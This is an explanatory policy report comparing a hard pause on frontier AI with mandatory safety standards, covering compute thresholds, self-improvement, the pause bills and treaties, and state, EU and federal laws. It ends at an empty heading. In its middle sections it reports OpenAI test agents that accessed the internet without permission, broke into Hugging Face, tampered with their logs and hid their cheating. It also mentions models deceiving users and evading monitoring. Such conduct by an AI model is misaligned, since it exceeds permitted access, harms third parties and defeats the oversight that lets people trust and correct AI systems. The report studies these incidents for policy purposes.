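# A hard pause or mandatory safety standards for frontier AI: how the two policies compare and how feasible each is

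## What is the choice between a pause and mandatory standards?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). There are two competing proposals for a near-term answer to the risks of these systems. A hard pause is a binding halt, preferably international, to training or developing AI systems above a stated limit, which ends only when stated conditions are met. Mandatory safety standards let development continue but place legal duties on frontier developers, such as risk assessments, audits and incident reports, and give the government the power to impose penalties and intervene.

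Supporters of a pause and supporters of mandatory standards share most of their worries. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list biological and cyber attacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and the erosion of checks on power within and between states and companies. The two sides disagree about whether companies can keep building at a tolerable risk until adequate rules are in place, and whether any government could enforce a pause.

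### Compute, efficiency and self-improvement

A law that pauses or regulates frontier AI has to specify which models it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

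Compute is only a rough guide to capability. According to the safety report, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its older GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. GPT-5's advantage comes from algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of capability.

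Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. The safety report cites a 2024 estimate of roughly two to six times a year. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter and found error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is ten times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says he might guess differently on another day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research group that wants an international halt, estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimates vary so widely because companies often keep their training compute secret, standard tests become too easy within a few years, and many of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models.

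This uncertainty matters for any law that sets a fixed compute limit. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency doubles each year, an equally capable model will need a quarter of that in two years. At Ho's best guess it will need a hundredth, and at the top of his interval one part in 2,500. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether a fixed limit would hold for a good while or become nearly meaningless within two years.

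Researchers also disagree about where the efficiency gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs more than from a stream of new ideas. In its experiments, the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. If the same holds at the frontier, a cap on compute would slow efficiency gains as well. Ho takes this result seriously, but he objects that the conclusion extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and he thinks better training data also explains an important part of the gains. Training data would presumably keep improving under a cap.

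Many people in this debate measure timelines in months because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

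AI already does part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are all Anthropic's measurements of its own work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. People still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) pointed out in August.

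In models of AI research, whether such a loop would speed itself up depends on r, the returns to research effort. New discoveries get harder to find as a field advances, while better AI adds more research labour. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if AI research were fully automated, r were at those levels and there were no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Ho describes the estimates as very uncertain and scattered on both sides of 1, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration. The evidence is thin, but it is enough to explain the hurry, because no legislature could start writing rules after such an acceleration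 had begun and expect to finish in time.

### From promises to a ban

Policies for frontier AI fall roughly on one scale, ordered by how much they constrain a developer.

| Policy | What a developer must do | Which side of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep promises that it wrote and can rewrite | Neither; the fallback if no law passes |
| Transparency laws | Publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | Mandatory standards, in their lightest form |
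| Mandatory audits | Let outsiders check its models and practices | Mandatory standards |
| Licensing | Get approval before it trains or releases a model | Mandatory standards, in their strictest form |
| Conditional pause | Stop if a test, an incident or a capability threshold triggers the halt | The overlap between the two |
| Hard pause | Stop above a stated limit now, until stated conditions hold | Hard pause |
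| Permanent ban | Stop for good | Neither; a pause with no exit |

The choice is between mandatory standards, which range from transparency laws to licensing and include the FRONTIER Act in Congress, and a hard pause, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed in a bill. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, has no row in the table because it could fit in almost any of them. Companies could agree on it among themselves, or a government could order it.

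The two policies overlap. A licensing agency that sets a safety test no company can pass has effectively imposed a pause, and a pause that ends once developers can prove their systems safe is effectively a very demanding standard. In practice, they differ in their default. Standards let a company build unless it fails a requirement, while a hard pause forbids building until somebody shows that the conditions for lifting it have been met.

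### How the choice arose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter proposing both policies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It was meant to give labs and independent experts time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

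Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped to pioneer deep learning, called the proposed six-month pause a terrible idea. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that no one could realistically carry out a moratorium without government enforcement, and that governments should not pause technologies they do not understand. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the labs did not pause, which supports Ng's first point. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that competition had locked executives in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

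The institute's next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, dropped both the six months and the comparison with a particular model. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered its release on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence for the institute as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, and the statement itself gives no compute limit or test that a regulator could use to recognise when developers are getting close.

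Support for the statement was broader than before. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a comment that Hardin quotes that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounted to a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the proposal is close to a strict licensing law.

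In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 of its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, a set of cyber-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI said all the evidence indicated that the agents were intent on solving the test they had been given. That offers some reassurance about the agents' motives but very little about whether they can be contained. Because the break-in happened during a company's own testing, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered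 it.

By then the US government was already interfering with releases, more through export controls and official pressure than through any safety law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks under export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They reasoned that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow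 down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating each have a reason to defect.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi supports this letter's request but describes it as preparation for future coordination, not a call to change the pace now. The signatories also disagree among themselves, as their comments reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google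 thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The demands grew sharper in September. In a joint letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on every frontier lab to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. Amodei argued for a slowdown in an essay, and leaders of several other companies joined him. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht attributed the timing to the speed of AI-assisted research and to the growing number of safety failures and internal incidents.

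### Two meanings of "moratorium"

American news reports use the word "moratorium" for two opposing policies. One is a halt to AI development. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used the word this way when it described the 2025 statement as support for a "superintelligence moratorium". So did Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, before the 2026 midterm elections. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* quotes him as saying that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because the country would lose its edge to China. He said the labs could slow themselves down if they wished.

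The other is a freeze on state AI laws. This usage took hold in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years and reporters called the plan a moratorium. Such a freeze is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It would restrict state legislators and leave developers with fewer duties, while a moratorium on development would put the heaviest duty on developers. A politician can support one and oppose the other. Steve Scalise, another House Republican leader, has supported broad bans on state AI rules, and Representative Kat Cammack of Florida argues that companies cannot survive under fifty different frameworks. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, fears that if Congress blocks the states, it will do nothing itself.

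## What would a hard pause stop, and when would it end?

The three main designs for a hard pause are a bill in the US Congress, a draft treaty from MIRI and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it in full on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on "advanced AI" and a licensing system that would start when the pause ends.

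The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar defines advanced AI as any system that takes 10²⁵ or more operations to train, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start at once and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

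*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

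MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further and would apply worldwide. It would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing AI systems.

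An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

PauseAI's proposal is the shortest. PauseAI (2024) wanted nobody to train a system stronger than GPT-4 until developers knew how to make such systems safe and the public had democratic control over them. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 threshold with "the most powerful general AI systems". The group wants individual countries, above all the United States, to pause now. It also wants a treaty, because it accepts that no country or company will hold back for long if its rivals carry on. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft text for a worldwide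 moratorium on dangerous AI development.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft agreement | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence, permanently; development of advanced AI, for a time | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training the most powerful general AI systems |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | GPT-4 in the 2024 version; "the most powerful" systems in the 2025 version |
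| Whom it binds | People and companies under US law | As many countries as possible, led by the US and China | Single countries at first, then all of them |
| Enforcement | A new federal department; prison and forced dissolution | An Executive Council and a technical body; sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects | National governments at first, then a treaty |
| What ends it | For the pause, a working department with rules in place; for the superintelligence ban, nothing | A way to develop superintelligence safely, potentially after decades | Knowledge of how to build such systems safely, and democratic control over them |

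### One training run under the Act and under the treaty

If the Act were in force, an American company could not start training a general-purpose model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute is well short of the largest runs to date but five times the Act's limit.

Now suppose the department opens, hires its staff and publishes its rules eighteen months later. The company obtains a charter, submits its development plan and starts training. The department monitors the model at every stage. If the model can resist shutdown commands, the department supervises the removal of that capability. The company must then apply for approval to release the model. So the Act would stop this run at first, and later give officials several more chances to stop it.

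The company could also wait for better algorithms. To stay under the 10²⁵ limit, it would have to train the same model with a fifth of the compute. At Ho's best guess, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, that would take about eight months, and his range implies anywhere from five months to two years and four months. The pause would not cover the smaller run, although the ban on superintelligence would still apply to the resulting model. Ho's estimates come from years when companies could train models of any size, and progress might well be slower under a pause. Even so, a fixed limit of 10²⁵ could become much less effective in less time than the government needs to set up a cabinet department.

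An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), addresses this by letting the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition of an "advanced" system by rule. The bill's own threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

Under MIRI's draft, the same run is fifty times the limit, and nothing the company filed could make it legal while the limit stood. If the company cut the run to 5×10²³ FLOP, it could apply for approval and train under supervision in a monitored facility.

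It could hardly do the work in secret on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. By rough arithmetic, sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would reach 10²² FLOP in one or two weeks but would need two to four years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit is therefore effective at reinforcing the ban on large runs, but much less effective against runs only slightly above the level at which monitoring starts.

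The company would gain less from waiting for better algorithms under the treaty than under the Act. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", as methods and data improve. They would therefore restrict research as well as training, and let the parties change the thresholds later. The research limits are the most intrusive part of the draft. A university group that found a much more efficient way to train models might break the agreement without ever training a large one. The sponsors' summary of the Act proposes no such limit on research. However, in their second press release, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That would restrict what AI systems can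 do, but human researchers could keep looking for better algorithms.

### Would the definitions cover existing models?

Inspectors can at least measure compute. The Act's harshest part, the permanent ban, depends instead on a definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within three weeks.

On 3 September Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". They also included any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September the press release defined it as a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", and no longer mentioned easy modification. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

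The September changes narrowed the definition a good deal. The old definition covered models that match people in a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what several companies say they already sell or soon will. The new one covers models that beat people in most domains. That is a higher bar, but how high depends on which people. If the comparison is with an average adult and the domains are mostly written ones, a prosecutor could argue that some current models meet it, since AI systems already solve hard exam questions. If the comparison is with the best expert in each field, the case would be much weaker. Stan's report on the bill text gives the wording as "most domains or tasks", so someone would also have to decide how to count tasks.

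The second test is also hard to use, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as skill at hacking or deceiving people, and reasonable experts would disagree about the inference.

The Act also deals with those lesser abilities directly. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these more mildly, as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because existing models already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face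 tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Scher and colleagues write that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If the Act bans every system that can deceive, it probably bans most chatbots on the market. If it only tells the department to watch for deception and have it removed, those chatbots could stay, though nobody yet knows how to remove it completely.

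MIRI's draft largely avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which no existing model comes close to. But that definition only states what the agreement is meant to prevent, while the prohibitions apply to compute, chips and research and would take effect long before superintelligence. They are meant to stop development before AI reaches even human level, because a system at that level could set off recursive self-improvement.

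Some models already in use took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4×10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5×10²⁴. Under the agreement, people could keep using both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute.

PauseAI's old limit, GPT-4, was easy to identify, but companies passed it years ago, so it would now ban work they have already done. The phrase "the most powerful general AI systems" stays current as AI advances, but a law that used it would need a figure or test to define which systems it covers. British drafters have the same problem. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, to prevent "artificial superintelligence systems". Bills like this, proposed by individual members without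 the government's backing, very rarely become law.

### What would end the pause, and who would decide?

The Act's pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, neither of which is evidence that AI has become safer. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing loose rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Senate could also prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, as could Congress by giving the department too little money to hire. The length of the pause would therefore depend more on politics in Washington than on AI safety research.

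Sanders had earlier proposed a pause that would be even harder to end. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes a bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would freeze the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the freeze. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). The moratorium would continue for as long as Congress was deadlocked, whereas the September bill allows an agency to end the pause without another vote.

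In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. They expect this might take decades. As evidence, they list easier problems that developers have not solved: users can still get models to break their restrictions, models exploit loopholes in their tasks, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

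A regulator could turn that list into a minimum standard for resuming, but on MIRI's own argument it would not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect the far harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, tests on weaker models can never fully show that stronger ones will be safe, and the agreement forbids anyone to build the stronger ones to find out. Either researchers find a theory of alignment they trust to hold for untested systems, or someone has to accept some risk. The draft allows a gradual exit, because the parties could raise the thresholds in small steps and test the models at each one, which would reduce the risk of each step but not remove it.

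It is also unclear who should weigh the evidence. The members of MIRI's Executive Council would be governments, and the two most powerful would each have a strong interest in what the other was allowed to build. If both had to agree to raise the limits, either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead sets "broad scientific consensus" as a condition, which a survey could roughly measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. By that measure, there was no consensus on safety. But the statement does not specify how small the share of doubters must be, or whether researchers whose employers want to resume development should have a say.

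Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a third possibility, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, a pause would begin when AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, determined that the risks had become unacceptable. Presumably the institutes could also decide when the risks had become acceptable again. They have more technical expertise than a council of governments and less financial interest than the companies, but governments fund them and can replace their leaders.

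Scientists cannot settle whether PauseAI's second condition, democratic control, has been met. Even if a company proved its system perfectly safe, the pause would continue until the public had a real say over how the company used it. The 2025 statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" raises a similar issue. If an elected legislature, the obvious judge, decided whether these conditions were met, a pause could continue for many years after the technical problems were solved.

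### Is a pause without a clear exit a ban?

A pause and a ban have the same effect on a company that wants to train a model next month, but they later give developers different incentives. Developers who know what they must prove to end a pause have a reason to pay for the research that would prove it. If nobody can tell them what to prove, they would do better to spend the money on lobbying for repeal or moving to a country without such a law. The Act's prohibition on superintelligence is a ban by this standard, and its sponsors call it permanent. It is stricter than the 2025 statement, which would allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met. MIRI's halt is meant to end, but if it lasted for decades without an agreed test, most people who now work in AI would experience it as a ban.

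Ending a pause by date alone can also be a mistake. The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months. That minimum was easy to understand and left no room for dispute about when it had been met, but six months can pass without anyone learning anything.

Among advocates of a pause, Scher and colleagues partly accept the charge. They agree that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, cost the industry money and surrender the American lead. A vague exit is worth accepting for someone who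 shares their estimate of the danger, but the argument has little force for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred thousand.

Others reply that a pause would not affect most AI. PauseAI stresses in *Mitigating pause failures* that it would ban "only the largest, general models". Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This reply is fair for the Act if the ban on precursor characteristics turns out to be narrow. It is weaker for MIRI's draft, which sets its limit below models already on the market and would also restrict some research.

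Casar also argues about who should bear the burden of proof. Companies currently decide for themselves how much risk to take, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders' office, MeriTalk reports, adds that major AI companies have said they would halt or pause if their technology ran ahead of their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A drug company knows what kind of trial the regulator will want to see, though it gets no promise that it may sell its product by a certain date. AI developers have no equivalent to that trial, and under the Act the new department would have to invent one during the pause.

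Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so they reject licensing as a solution. The Act would end its pause by handing the decision to such a regulator. If Scher and colleagues are right, development could resume under the regulator's rules with alignment, the main safety problem, still unsolved. But their treaty could hold back useful systems for decades if they are too pessimistic.

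## What do mandatory safety standards require?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Most of these measures require companies to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. They differ on whether outsiders check the companies' work and whether a government can stop a model it considers dangerous.

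### Laws already passed

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
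| First proposed | April 2021 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Duties start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time from proposal to duties | Four years and four months | Just under a year | 22 months |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes | No | No |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Sanders and Casar would start their pause at the same level. The European Commission can change the Act's threshold as the technology develops. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw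 or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

The Act has been slow to regulate general-purpose models. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and did not include these models, so the Parliament and the member states had to add them during the negotiations. Companies that already had a model on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

California was much faster, partly because it required less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But a company that publishes its framework, follows it and reports on time complies with the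 law, however risky its next model may be. In 2026 California addressed outside checks on developers' work through SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

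Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier safety bill, SB 315. It did so before two members of Congress released a bipartisan federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act.

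A legislature can therefore put a disclosure law into effect within one or two years. Of the three laws in the table, the only one that lets officials stop a model took more than four years, but it also covers many other uses of AI. Three cases are too few to show that a law with this power has to take that long.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

No federal law yet puts comparable duties on frontier developers. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. Days later, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office described the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as a way to turn leading state rules on transparency,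 audits and whistleblowers into national standards.

On 23 July the two introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot avoid coverage by splitting the training into stages. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

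| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on the risks of internal use |
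| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent tens of billions on training.

Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a company keeps the promises in its own framework, and an independent verification organisation assesses whether those promises are good enough. The organisation can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and it must report to the government and the company at least every six months. This assessment goes well beyond SB 53, under which a company can comply by following a weak framework.

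The verifier must judge whether a framework is adequate by comparing the model's expected benefits with its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Protection is adequate if the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so a developer could defend a fairly dangerous model by pointing to the diseases it might help cure. Scher and colleagues would probably not consider this a safety standard, because they would not accept even a small chance of human extinction.

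A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the verifiers. The bill lets this official raise the compute threshold but never lower it, which is an odd choice because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The largest companies would probably remain covered, because they keep training bigger models. But a smaller company that reached today's frontier in a year or two might use too little compute to enter even the lowest tier.

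Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had protected them from retaliation. The sponsors did strengthen incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that they cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

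### How soon would the federal duties start?

If Congress enacted the July bill on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until late December, to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors by 1 July 2028.

Verifiers could take longer to put in place. A very large developer must hire one within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. If that licence came at the end of March 2028, a company could wait until the end of March 2029, twenty-one months after enactment. The Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding that every part of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If no applicant met that standard, the duty to hire a verifier would never start.

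The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that also relied on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. It warned that the evaluation methods, the measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and the supply of certified assessors "do not yet exist" and would take years to build. The FRONTIER Act tries to attract verifiers by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries they cause by wilful misconduct. That would probably bring in more applicants, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry.

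The regulator would also have to be built from scratch. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's post, while the rest of the bill gives it many duties due within 180 days. The bill's only funding comes from registration fees, which may cover only the cost of the register.

The bill sets no such delay for the power to stop a model, so the Secretary of Commerce could use it from the day of enactment, before any company had published a framework or hired a verifier.

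### Who could stop a model?

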